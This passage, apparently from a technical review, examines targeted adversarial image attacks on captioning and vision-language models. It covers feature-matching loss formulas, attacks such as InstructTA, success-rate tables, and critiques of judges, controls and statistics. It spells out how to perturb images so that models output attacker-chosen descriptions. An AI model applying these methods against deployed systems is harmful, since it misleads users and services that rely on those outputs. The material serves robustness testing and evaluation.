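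Other papers have a judge score similarity from 0 to 1 and set a pass mark. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, use 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses 0.3. On Shahgir and colleagues' scale, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two texts share a general theme but describe different things. If a judge's score for the truck fell in that range, the attack would fail with a pass mark of 0.5 but succeed with 0.3.

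Changing the judge can affect the measured success rate as much as changing the pass mark, even when the two judges' scores are strongly correlated. Shahgir and colleagues scored the same 36,000 caption pairs with two judge models, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra. The scores had a correlation of 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. With the pass mark at 0.5, one attack's average success rate was 72.6 percent with Qwen-3.8-27B and 82.4 percent with GPT-6.1 Terra. On a harder set of images, the rates were 53.6 and 68.6 percent.

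Studies with human labels have found much larger errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared three general-purpose judges with human votes on 596 model responses. The judges were right 81 to 94 percent of the time when they labelled a response harmful, but they found only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that specialised safety judges often did little better than chance on responses to attacks. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, so the sample leaves out many easy cases.

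Both studies are about harmful text, so their error rates may not apply to caption comparison. A judge can be much more accurate when the question is narrower. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge that checked whether answers were correct agreed with a human on 99.0 percent of 300 items and accepted no answer that the human had marked wrong. None of these studies compares a judge's verdicts on attacked captions with people's, so testers have to do that for their own system.

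Checking the judge requires outputs from the attack itself and more than one human rater. Liu and Lao checked their judge against another language model, but agreement between two models does not show that either agrees with people. Several raters are needed because people also disagree with one another. In *VELA* (2025), six people rated long captions, and their relevance ratings had an average rank correlation with the reference ratings of only 0.41 on one test set and 0.51 on the other.

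With those labels, a tester can correct the judged success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the judged success rate, q₁ is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of failures that it rejects. The formula matters most when few attacks succeed, because even a small error rate among many failures produces a lot of false successes. If q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, a true success rate of 4 percent appears as 32.4 percent.

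If the judge accepts 90 percent of real successes and rejects 99 percent of failures, the corrected success rate for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.031/0.89, or 3.5 percent. If it instead rejects 97 percent of failures, the corrected rate is 1.3 percent. Because the judge accepted only 41 outputs, the simplest check is for people to read all of them, along with a sample of the rejected ones to look for successes the judge missed.

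### Controls

A success rate also needs comparison runs that show what would have happened without the attack:

- Clean images. The tester compares descriptions of the unaltered images with the target texts. Across six models, Wang, Ma and colleagues' judge accepted between 0 and 4 of 1,000 clean outputs, and none from LLaVA-1.5, so chance matches are unlikely to explain the 41. This control does not measure the judge's errors on attacked outputs, which are often closer to the target and harder to judge.
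- Random noise. The tester changes every pixel value by a random amount within the same budget and saves the image in the same format. Noise alone can change some outputs, as it did with Evtimov and colleagues' meme classifiers. Mild cropping or compression is a useful extra control, since a model that fails on those has a problem that does not require an attacker. If the model samples its words at random, the tester should also describe each clean image twice.
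- Unrelated source and target pairs. Turning a bus into a truck is much easier than turning a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. Random pairing, which Zini and colleagues use, makes most pairs unrelated but can still produce a few close ones. The tester should remove any pair whose clean description the judge already accepts as a match.
- Several budgets. In Shahgir and colleagues' tests, one attack succeeded on 22.5 percent of image pairs at 8/255 and 61.6 percent at 16/255. A result at only one budget could make the same model look fairly safe or badly exposed.

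Zini and colleagues report no control with clean images or noise, and no human check of their judge. These omissions matter most for their untargeted success rates, all at least 93 percent, because any change of meaning counts as a success. Without a control, readers cannot tell how much of those rates is due to the attack.

### The margin of error

Even with a perfect judge, 41 successes in 1,000 attacks give only an estimate of the true success rate. For s successes in n attacks, a common 95 percent confidence interval is

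p̃ ± 1.96 × √( p̃(1 − p̃) / ñ ), with ñ = n + 3.84 and p̃ = (s + 1.92) / ñ

For s = 41 and n = 1,000, p̃ is 42.92/1,003.84 = 0.0428 and the margin is 0.0125, so the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.5 percent. With 4 successes in 100 attacks, almost the same rate, the interval would run from 1.2 to 10.2 percent. Lee and colleagues give a longer formula that adds the uncertainty from the judge's error rates.

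*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which kind of randomness an interval covers. Zini and colleagues, for example, report a targeted success rate of 9.2 ± 0.8 percent for one model, where 0.8 is the standard deviation over four runs. If the runs used the same 1,000 image pairs, the standard deviation measures how much the result varies between runs, but not how much it might change with other images. For a single run, the formula above gives an interval of about 7.6 to 11.2 percent.

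Comparing two attacks on the same images calls for a paired test, which looks only at the images where one attack succeeded and the other failed. Shahgir and colleagues use McNemar's test, which is paired, and adjust the results for the number of comparisons. In one comparison, a gain of 1.73 percentage points over 3,000 image pairs had a p-value of 0.044, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Adjusting for 42 tests raised it to 0.089, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

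## Forcing a chosen description by copying another image's features

Feature matching can make a captioning model describe a tank as an ambulance. The attacker chooses a photograph of an ambulance, which the model already describes in roughly the desired words, and alters the tank picture, within the perturbation budget, until the encoder gives both images nearly the same features. The language decoder then writes its caption from those features, although a person still sees a tank.

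### Why it should work with any decoder

Let g(x) be the features that a model computes from an image x, including any resizing or cropping, and let q be the prompt. If the decoder receives nothing else about the image, the probability of a description y has the form

p(y | x, q) = F(g(x), q)

where F is the connector and the decoder together. Suppose the attacker finds an altered image x′ with g(x′) = g(xₜ), where xₜ is the target image. Then

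p(y | x′, q) = p(y | xₜ, q) for every description y and every prompt q

The attacker does not need to know F. The equality holds for any decoder. It also holds if the connector takes the prompt as an input, and if the prompt asks a question such as "What vehicle is this?" instead of requesting a caption. If the decoder samples words at random, the outputs for x′ and xₜ may be worded differently, but so may the outputs of two runs on xₜ.

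The argument fails if the decoder also receives information about the image by another route. For example, a service might run a separate text reader on each upload and add the result to the prompt. The altered tank picture would not reproduce the text reader's result for the other image.

In practice, an attack also cannot make g(x′) exactly equal to g(xₜ), but it can reduce the distance between them. The encoder in ViT-GPT2 outputs 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers, while the image has 150,528 pixel values. The attacker would have to meet more conditions than there are values to adjust, and can change each value only slightly.

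How much the remaining distance matters depends on the decoder. Suppose that, given the target image's features, the decoder assigns "ambulance" a probability of 0.50 and "truck" 0.40 at some point in the caption. A small error in the features could change these to 0.44 and 0.46. A decoder that always picks the most likely word would then write "truck" and choose the rest of the caption based partly on that word. If "ambulance" had started at 0.95, a much poorer match would have been enough to keep it the most likely word. An attacker without access to the decoder cannot tell which case applies.

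An attack can also fail even when the attacker measures a small feature distance on their own machine. The attacker may have matched features that the decoder does not use, such as the class token in a model that passes on only the patch tokens. The service may also resize or compress the image differently, so that its encoder computes different features from the same file.

### The limits of a target image

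At best, matching a target image's features makes the model give the altered image the same caption it would give the target. That caption may differ from the text the attacker wants, a gap that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call "semantic loss" in *Ask, Attend, Attack*. They consider an attacker who starts with a target text, uses an image generator to draw it, and matches the drawing's features. For the text "a man is watching tv", the generator drew the scene accurately, but the captioning model described the drawing as a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant. Even a perfect copy of the drawing's features would therefore have produced the wrong caption.

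The attacker can reduce semantic loss by choosing a better target image. Someone who can run the whole model, or submit queries to it, can caption several candidates and keep the one whose caption fits best. With only the encoder, the attacker has to guess, and a plain photograph dominated by the wanted object is probably the safest choice. This method cannot produce wording that no image would elicit, so an attacker who needs an exact sentence of that kind is better off with full access to the model.

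A tester should record the model's caption for each target image before the attack, then score the attacked output against both that caption and the attacker's chosen text. If the output matches the caption but not the text, the attacker chose a poor target image. If it matches neither, the attack did not copy the features well enough.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Feature matching is older than its use on captioning models. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, applied it to image classifiers by solving

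minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(xₜ)‖² subject to |x′ − x| < δ for every pixel value

where x is the source image, φₖ is the output of the network's k-th layer and δ is the budget, usually 10/255. They took 100 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and matched features at a late layer of a classifier called Caffenet. The classifier never gave an altered image the label of its source, and in 95 percent of cases gave it the label of the target. On other networks the share was 97 to 100 percent. The attack itself did not use the labels.

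The match was only approximate. This table gives the distance that remained after the attack, as a share of the original distance between the source and target features:

| Caffenet layer | Numbers in the layer | δ = 5/255 | δ = 10/255 | δ = 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (Conv2) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Late (FC7) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The 95 percent success rate was thus possible with about an eighth of the distance to the target features left. A caption may need a closer match than a label, because a caption has many words that can go wrong. The late layer was much easier to match than the early one. This favours an attacker on a captioning model, because the decoder usually takes its features from late in the encoder. However, ViT-GPT2's encoder outputs about 37 times as many numbers as Caffenet's FC7 layer, which may make its output harder to match. The number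 of features is not the only factor, as Sabour and colleagues got closer to the target on a layer with 64,896 numbers than on one with 43,264.

They also tested whether near-linear behaviour, which Goodfellow and colleagues use to explain adversarial examples, could account for these results. When they replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, at least 80 percent of the distance to the other image's features remained. Small changes that add up linearly are therefore not enough to copy those features.

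Training may not cause the weakness. In a version of Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, the attack at 10/255 also left 0.12 of the distance at the late layer. But after Caffenet was fine-tuned on a dataset of photographic styles, attacks on the late layer often stopped far from the target. Sabour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the features, so that the distance between them was no longer a useful loss. If the same happens in captioning models, fine-tuning could hinder even an attacker who has the fine-tuned weights, but the evidence is one observation on an old type of network.

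### Matching a text instead of an image

OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder to match its image encoder, so an attacker can skip the target image and maximise

cos( s(x′), T(yₜ) )

where s(x′) is the image's summary vector, T is the text encoder and yₜ is the target text.

Targeting a text directly saves the attacker from choosing an image, but the shared-features argument no longer applies. Image and text vectors are far apart even when the text correctly describes the image. In Lapid and Sipper's tests, clean images and their human captions had average CLIP scores of only 0.26 to 0.36. Moving an image towards a text therefore does not give it the features of any real image that fits the text. CLIP also builds the summary vector from the class token, which many decoders never receive.

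Some encoders, such as the one in ViT-GPT2, which learned from ImageNet labels, have no matching text encoder, so an attacker cannot match image features to the target text directly. The attacker can instead turn the text into an image and copy that image's features, as in the attack that Zeng and colleagues describe and in INSTRUCTTA by Wang, Ma and colleagues, but this conversion loses some of the text's meaning.

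### A generator that attacks a whole class of images

Aafaq and Akhtar trained a neural network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. It takes a fixed list of 100 random numbers and outputs a pattern the size of an image. They scale the pattern by ε, add it to the source image and run the sum through the captioning model's encoder, without its classification layer. They use the squared distance between the resulting features and the target image's features to work out how the perturbation should change, then train the generator to output the improved version. The printed loss for training the generator takes the logarithm of the perturbation, whose values can be negative, so anyone repeating the work would have to find out how the code rescales them.

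They trained the generator on images from one source class, with a single target image picked at random from another class. Since its input is fixed, the trained generator should output the same perturbation for every image in the source class. Finding one shared perturbation is harder than altering each image separately, but attacking a new image then takes almost no computation.

The tests used photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, and two older captioning models. Show-and-Tell receives the image features once, before the first word. Show-Attend-and-Tell uses them again at every word. An attack succeeded if the altered image's caption matched the model's caption for the target image, so semantic loss did not count against it. The table gives success rates in percent:

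| Criterion | Show-and-Tell, ε = 0.05 | Show-and-Tell, largest ε | Show-Attend-and-Tell, ε = 0.05 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR above 0.15 | 71.3 | 90.1 | 74.6 | 95.3 |
| METEOR above 0.20 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 50.4 | 73.5 | 58.6 | 81.5 |
| Exact match | 31.9 | 64.1 | 39.3 | 66.7 |

Pixel values in this study run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 is 0.025 of the range, or about 6.4/255, which is half the size of Lapid and Sipper's 0.05. The paper's table captions and column headings give different values for the largest budget, 0.25 and 0.3, which are about 32/255 and 38/255.

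The exact-match rates are the most convincing part of these results, because two unrelated photographs rarely get the same full sentence by chance and counting exact matches doesn't require a judge or a pass mark. However, models of this generation may reuse stock sentences, which would make an exact match easier to achieve than with a current vision-language model.

Aafaq and Akhtar suggest that Show-Attend-and-Tell is slightly easier to attack because it depends on the image features for every word it generates. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

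At ε = 0.05, 93.7 percent of the captions that missed the lowest METEOR threshold still contained at least one keyword from the target caption. A keyword was a word in the target caption that was also among the classifier's top three guesses. An attacker who only wants to insert an object might count those captions as successes.

The study also compares its result with earlier attacks on the encoder's classification layer, which succeeded 22.4 and 34.5 percent of the time. Its own attack succeeded 64.1 percent of the time on Show-and-Tell, though the comparison mistakenly gives 66.7 percent, which is the rate for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The earlier attacks used different images and a looser definition of success, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Wang, Yao and colleagues likewise found that, for classifiers, attacks on a shared component's features worked far better than attacks on its labels.

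### Lapid and Sipper's attack on ViT-GPT2

Lapid and Sipper optimise each image separately. Their targeted attack minimises

L = 1 − cos(g(xₜ), g(x′)) + λ‖x − x′‖, subject to |x − x′| < ε for every pixel value

The first part, 1 − cos, falls to 0 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The last part penalises the total size of the change, weighted by λ = 0.1. For the untargeted attack, they replace the first part with cos(g(x), g(x′)), which pushes the features away from those of the original image. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and drops to a tenth of its value when the loss has not improved for 30 rounds. They do not give the total number of rounds.

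They drew 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 captioned images. They first removed images whose clean caption had a CLIP text similarity below 0.7 with the human caption, to leave out those that ViT-GPT2 already described wrongly.

In one targeted example at ε = 0.05, Lapid and Sipper altered an image of a man on a motorcycle to copy the features of an image of a skier, and the model produced the skier's caption word for word: "A person riding skis down a snow covered slope". In another, the model described a clothing store as a little boy in a swimming pool with a surfboard, although the target's own caption didn't mention a surfboard. In an untargeted example, the model described a man with a guitar on a wooden bench as a woman in front of a bunch of bananas.

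The overall results are harder to interpret. They are average CLIP scores, which the paper describes as the similarity between an image and a caption:

| ε | Untargeted, clean | Untargeted, attacked | Targeted, clean | Targeted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.301 | 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.286 | 0.134 |

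The fall is reasonable evidence that the untargeted attack made the captions worse. For the targeted attack, it shows that the captions fit the original images less well, but not that they matched the targets. An attack that gave every image the same unrelated caption could produce the same fall. Lapid and Sipper write that the model often output the exact target caption, but they do not report how often.

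The clean scores are also inconsistent. They range from 0.261 to 0.364, but they should be almost the same in every row because the budget has no effect on a clean image. Chance in the choice of photographs cannot explain this range, since with 1,000 images and a standard deviation of about 0.03, the average should vary by only about 0.001 from one draw to the next. Something else must have changed between rows, perhaps how the images were selected or scored, so comparisons between budgets are unreliable.

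Lapid and Sipper noticed that larger budgets did not lower the score further, and suggest that visible artifacts make the model more cautious. A simpler possible explanation is the loss's penalty on the size of the change. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by 0.05 gives ‖x − x′‖ = 0.05 × √150,528 = 19.4, and a penalty of 1.94. If the source and target features start with a cosine similarity of 0 or more, a perfect match improves the first part of the loss by at most 1. To end with a lower loss than it started with, an attack must then keep the typical change (the root mean square) below about 0.026 per pixel value, whatever ε allows. The untargeted attack has a limit of about 0.052 for the same reason. If the code follows the printed formula on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.3 would have allowed little extra change overall.

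The paper is also unclear about which encoder the attack used. Its threat model gives the attacker the trained encoder from the complete captioning model, but its description of the experiment names a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, which could mean Google's public original, before the developer fine-tuned ViT-GPT2 on captions. The paper gives no link to code that would settle the question. The results would show that the attack survives fine-tuning only if it used the original weights, so a tester should not cite them as evidence either way.

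The attack succeeded on Hugging Face's hosted copy of ViT-GPT2, but the host was running the same public model, so the test does not show that the attack works against a private decoder. Lapid and Sipper also do not report how many images they submitted.

### A second test of the same attack

Zeng and colleagues supply the comparison with the target that Lapid and Sipper left out. They ran Lapid and Sipper's attack on ViT-GPT2 and Show-Attend-and-Tell, and scored the outputs against the attacker's target text. They then repeated it with CLIP's image encoder in place of the one inside each captioning model:

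| Images | ViT-GPT2, METEOR | ViT-GPT2, CLIP text similarity | Show-Attend-and-Tell, METEOR | Show-Attend-and-Tell, CLIP text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.201 | 0.640 | 0.210 | 0.646 |
| Attacked with the model's own encoder | 0.414 | 0.821 | 0.382 | 0.782 |
| Attacked with CLIP's encoder | 0.206 | 0.639 | 0.211 | 0.648 |

The attack moved the captions well towards the target text when the attacker used the captioning model's own encoder, but had almost no targeted effect with a different one, so its success depended on knowing the encoder. Sabour and colleagues saw something similar with classifiers. On average, other networks misclassified 54 percent of the adversarial images made using one network, but they did not consistently give them the target's label.

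The scores include semantic loss, so they probably understate how well the attack copied the target images. But the attack was also allowed large pixel changes. Zeng and colleagues limit the average change per pixel value to 25, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas Lapid and Sipper's ε = 0.05 limits the largest change to 12.75. At an average change of 15, METEOR on ViT-GPT2 was still 0.398. The scores are averages and don't measure how often the attack succeeded.

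### Four newer models

Zini and colleagues measured success rates for recent vision-language models. They paired 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with random target images, then altered each photograph over 50 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its features and the target's.

The untargeted attack instead maximises the squared difference from the original image's features. The altered and original images are identical at the start, so the difference and its gradient are both zero. Zini and colleagues therefore add random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth before the first step.

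After each attack, the captioning model described the altered image in one sentence, and another language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged the result. The rates are averages over four runs, in percent:

| Model | Encoder parameters | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.10 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 442 million | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
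| FastVLM-7B | 125 million | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 670 million | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 424 million | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

Feature matching also works on Granite-Vision and FastVLM, not just on the small captioning models of earlier studies. Success rates of a quarter to two fifths are high for random image pairs, most of which are unrelated. Semantic loss does not lower these rates, because the judge compares the output with the description of the target image.

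The attack also needs little compute. Computing gradients only through the encoder, which holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of each model's parameters, cut memory use on an 80 GB graphics processor from about 44–47 percent to 13–16 percent. Attacking one image took about 100 seconds on Qwen2.5-VL. An attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, but Zini and colleagues describe it in too little detail to show that the comparison was fair. At 100 seconds each, 1,000 images would take about 28 hours on one processor, which most testers could manage.

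Two details of the method could affect the rates. The paper does not give the step size, and if the steps were too small, the attack could not have made full use of the larger budgets. The printed algorithm also keeps each pixel value within the budget after every step, but not within the valid range from 0 to 1. A white pixel could therefore end up brighter than white, and saving the image as an ordinary file would remove that part of the perturbation. The paper does not specify whether the images were saved to files before testing.

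### Why the targeted rates differ so much

The gap between 41.2 percent for Granite-Vision and 2.0 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision is too large to be noise between runs. Zini and colleagues regard Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks and suggest studying its architecture. They did not test what causes the gap, so that explanation and the ones that follow are conjecture.

Encoder size explains little. The encoders of Granite-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision are almost the same size, and the smallest encoder, FastVLM's, has the second-highest rate.

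Phi-3.5-Vision's 2 percent success rate may include few real successes. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the usual version of ImageNet are dog breeds. If the photographs came evenly from all categories, both images would show a dog in about 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4 percent of random pairs. The judge counts two descriptions as a match if they have the same main object, so it could pass many of these pairs even if the attack did nothing. The success rate stays between 1.6 and 2.0 percent at every budget, which fits this explanation.

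Untargeted attacks succeed against Phi-3.5-Vision 93 percent of the time but targeted ones almost never do, possibly because the targeted attack matched the wrong features. Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each model because some models expose intermediate layers and others only a final output. If the code for Phi-3.5-Vision optimised an output that the decoder does not use, pushing that output far from its original value would probably also disturb the features that the decoder does use, and so spoil the description. Steering the output towards a target would not necessarily bring those other features closer to the target's. This would explain the high untargeted and very low targeted rates in the table, but so would real resistance to steering.

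The optimisation may also suit some encoders better than others. If the code used the raw gradient, as the printed algorithm does, the size of each step would depend on the scale of the encoder's features, and the same step size could be too small for one model and too large for another. Fifty steps may also be too few. On Granite-Vision, doubling the budget from 0.10 to 0.20 brought no gain, which suggests that something other than the budget limited the attack. The budget did matter on Qwen2.5-VL, where the rate more than doubled between 0.05 and 0.10.

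Differences in image handling are another possible explanation. A squared difference requires two sets of features of the same size, so the source and target must enter the encoder in the same format. If a model cuts images into tiles, or adjusts the number of patches to the image's shape, resizing both images to a common format could make the test differ from normal use. The paper does not describe this resizing step.

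The judge could also contribute to the gap of 39 percentage points. It belongs to the same Granite family as the most vulnerable model and may more readily match descriptions written in that model's style. This effect alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is unknown without scores for clean images.

A tester who has the whole model can separate most of these explanations with three checks:

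1. Save the target image's features at the point where the attack measures them, and put them in place of the source image's features at that same point. If the model does not then describe the target image, the attack is matching the wrong features or missing some of them.
2. Report the remaining feature distance as a share of the starting distance, as Sabour and colleagues did. If most of the distance remains, the optimisation has failed, and the tester should try more steps and other step sizes before calling the model robust.
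3. Save the altered image as a file, load it through the service's own preprocessing and measure the distance again. A large increase means that rounding, resizing or compression is undoing the attack.

If the first check succeeds and the distance stays small in the other two, but the description is still wrong, the decoder needs a closer match than the attack achieved. A low success rate is good evidence about the model itself only in this case, though a stronger attack on the same encoder might still find a close enough match.

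## Forcing a description when the prompt and the connector are unknown

An attacker who could copy the target image's encoder features exactly would not need to know the prompt or the connector. Real attacks leave some mismatch in these features, and the connector determines how much of it reaches the language decoder. An attacker who has the connector's weights can use the perturbation budget to reduce the differences that the connector passes on, while an attacker without them may waste part of the budget on differences that the connector discards.

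In some models, the connector also takes the prompt as input, so its output depends on text the attacker has never seen.

### Features that change with the prompt

InstructBLIP's connector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors. These vectors take in weighted mixtures of the image encoder's output and exchange information with the words of the prompt, so the prompt affects what they take from the image (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023, *InstructBLIP*). A linear layer then converts the 32 resulting vectors into input for the decoder.

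The encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers each, or 361,856 numbers in total. The Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 in total, about 7 percent as many. The 32 vectors might hold mostly information about the coat when the question is "What colour is the coat?" and mostly information about the sky when it is "What is the weather like?" An attacker who matched the target's features only for the coat question could leave a large mismatch for the weather question.

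The prompt affects these features. When Dai and colleagues removed it from the Q-Former's input, one version's accuracy fell from 52.2 to 36.8 percent on a set of video questions, but only from 49.2 to 48.2 percent on a set of questions about photographs. They report captioning only as part of an average over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. That average fell from 100.8 to 98.9, so the effect on plain descriptions may be small.

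Many connectors, including LLaVA's, do not take the prompt as input. BLIP-2's Q-Former produces the same features for every question, and MiniGPT-4 reuses it. In these models, an unknown prompt affects only the decoder.

Even with InstructBLIP, an attacker who only wants to spoil the answers barely needs the prompt. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, altered 32 photographs and then asked the model 50 questions about each. The attacker had the weights of the model's encoder and Q-Former, and either knew the questions or used random ones about other pictures. The table gives the model's score out of 100 after the attack, compared with 78.0 on clean images, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

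| Questions used to make the image | Attack on the Q-Former's output | Attack through the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 real questions | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| 25 random questions | 44.1 | 54.5 |
| 1 random question | 45.7 | 62.8 |

Not knowing the questions made almost no difference when the attack changed the Q-Former's output, but it made the attack at least 12 points less effective when it used the decoder's answers. The paper acknowledges that it cannot yet explain why unrelated questions work. The result may not carry over to targeted attacks, which must put particular information into the features rather than just disturb what is there.

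### InstructTA step by step

InstructTA, the attack by Wang, Ma and colleagues for a known encoder and an unknown prompt, has five steps:

1. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, draws a target image xₜ from the target text yₜ.
2. GPT-4 reads the target text and guesses a prompt that could have led to it. For one text about food, it guessed "Can you describe what's in the picture you're looking at related to food?" The real prompt was "What are the essential components depicted in this image?"
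3. GPT-4 paraphrases the guess nine times, which gives a set Q of ten prompts.
4. The attacker builds a surrogate M from a vision encoder and a public Q-Former. M(x, p) stands for the features it computes from image x under prompt p.
5. PGD alters the source image, drawing two prompts pᵢ and pⱼ at random from Q at each step.

The attack minimises

L = E‖M(x′, pᵢ) − M(xₜ, pⱼ)‖² − s(x′) · T(yₜ), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value

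where E is the average over the random prompts. The last term is ordinary text matching, with s(x′) as the image's summary vector and T(yₜ) as the text's.

Using different prompts for the two images has a useful effect. If the draws are independent, the first term equals

‖m(x′) − m(xₜ)‖² + v(x′) + v(xₜ)

where m is an image's average features over the ten prompts, and v is the average squared distance of its features from that average. The attack cannot change v(xₜ). It therefore moves the altered image's average features towards the target's and also makes them vary less with the wording of the prompt.

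The loss does not weight its two terms, so their balance depends on the scale of the features. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient. Where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel value, the larger one determines the direction of the update, so a surrogate with larger feature values could outweigh the text term.

Wang, Ma and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255. To get the target texts, they paired each of 1,000 COCO photographs with one of 11 prompts and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write the answers. All 11 prompts ask for a general description, for example "What does this picture represent?", so the tests show little about how the attack works when a service uses a more specific prompt.

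### Success rates on six models

For every victim, the surrogate M used the encoder and Q-Former from InstructBLIP. The text-matching term always used the victim's own encoder, as did the simple text-matching and image-matching attacks in the last two columns. The rates are the percentages of outputs that the GPT-4 judge accepted:

| Victim | Same encoder as M? | Connector compared with M's | InstructTA | Text matching alone | Image matching alone |
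|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | yes | related Q-Former | 51.9 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| InstructBLIP | yes | same or sister version | 30.0 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | yes | related Q-Former | 16.4 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| CogVLM | no | different | 10.3 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | different | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Otter | no | different | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The surrogate's Q-Former comes from the same model family as InstructBLIP's, so the InstructBLIP result does not test an unknown connector. BLIP-2's connector is also closely related, because Dai and colleagues made InstructBLIP's Q-Former by training BLIP-2's further. Each of the three victims with an unrelated connector also has a different encoder from M, so the tests cannot show how much of the drop from 51.9 to 4.1 percent comes from the connector.

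A shared encoder and a related connector do not guarantee a high success rate. The attack succeeded three times as often on BLIP-2 as on MiniGPT-4. If MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's Q-Former unchanged, as Dai and colleagues describe, the same altered image should produce nearly the same Q-Former output in both models, so the difference likely arises later, in the linear layer, the decoder or the judging. Dai and colleagues observe that MiniGPT-4 tends to write long answers. A long answer gives the judge more details to reject.

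InstructTA beat the better simple attack by 10.5 percentage points on BLIP-2 and by 6.7 on InstructBLIP. If the gain came from guessing the prompt, it should have been larger on InstructBLIP, because only InstructBLIP's connector uses the prompt. The gain on BLIP-2 more likely comes from matching features taken after a Q-Former, which are closer to what the decoder receives.

### What each part contributes

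Wang, Ma and colleagues removed parts of the attack and tested the rest on BLIP-2:

| Version | Success on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|
| Full attack, 10 prompts | 51.9% |
| Full attack, 50 prompts | 52.9% |
| Full attack, 1 prompt | 50.4% |
| No text matching, 10 prompts | 47.2% |
| No text matching, 1 prompt | 32.4% |

Paraphrasing added 14.8 percentage points without text matching but only 1.5 with it, a difference of 15 images in 1,000 that could be chance. The two methods seem to have much the same effect. Plain image matching reached 41.4 percent without any connector, which is better than the stripped-down version in the last row, so adding a Q-Former and one guessed prompt can weaken an attack.

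BLIP-2 is an odd choice for these tests because its Q-Former ignores the prompt. Its features are the same for every question, so the paraphrases cannot have helped by covering differences between questions. They may instead have varied the surrogate's features from step to step, which would stop the perturbation from relying on quirks of one version. Repeating the tests on InstructBLIP would show whether paraphrasing also helps against an unknown prompt.

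The same problem affects a test in which the researchers shuffled the prompts, so that each image was paired with a different prompt from the one for its target text. InstructTA still succeeded on 56.1 percent of images, but this was again on BLIP-2. The result shows that the decoder tolerates rewording among 11 similar prompts.

The success rate rose with the perturbation budget from 12.7 percent at 2/255 to 34.9 percent at 4/255 and 60.5 percent at 16/255, but was no higher at 64/255 (60.4 percent). Something other than the budget must cause most of the remaining failures.

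One possible cause is the generated target image. In the giraffe example from LLaVA-1.5, where the output left out both people, Stable Diffusion had drawn three giraffes instead of two, with a man but no woman. Wang, Ma and colleagues blame the inaccurate drawing and suggest using a better image generator. The drawing explains why the output left out the woman but not the man, so the attack also failed to copy part of the picture.

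### Why text matching almost failed on LLaVA-1.5

Text matching with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder succeeded on only 18 of 1,000 images. This is weak evidence that LLaVA resists such attacks, because a later test had much higher success rates. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 37.6 percent success for text matching on an original LLaVA model, also with the model's own encoder and a budget of 8/255. Image matching reached 47.3 percent, compared with 1.0 percent in the earlier test.

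No experiment isolates the cause, so the following explanations are inferences:

- The target texts differ. Cao and colleagues used short COCO captions, while GPT-4V's answers to requests such as "Compose an elaborate depiction of the presented picture" were probably longer, with more details to get wrong.
- The optimisation differs. Cao and colleagues took 200 steps instead of 100 and used a method that carries momentum over from earlier steps.
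- The victims differ in version, decoder size and input size.
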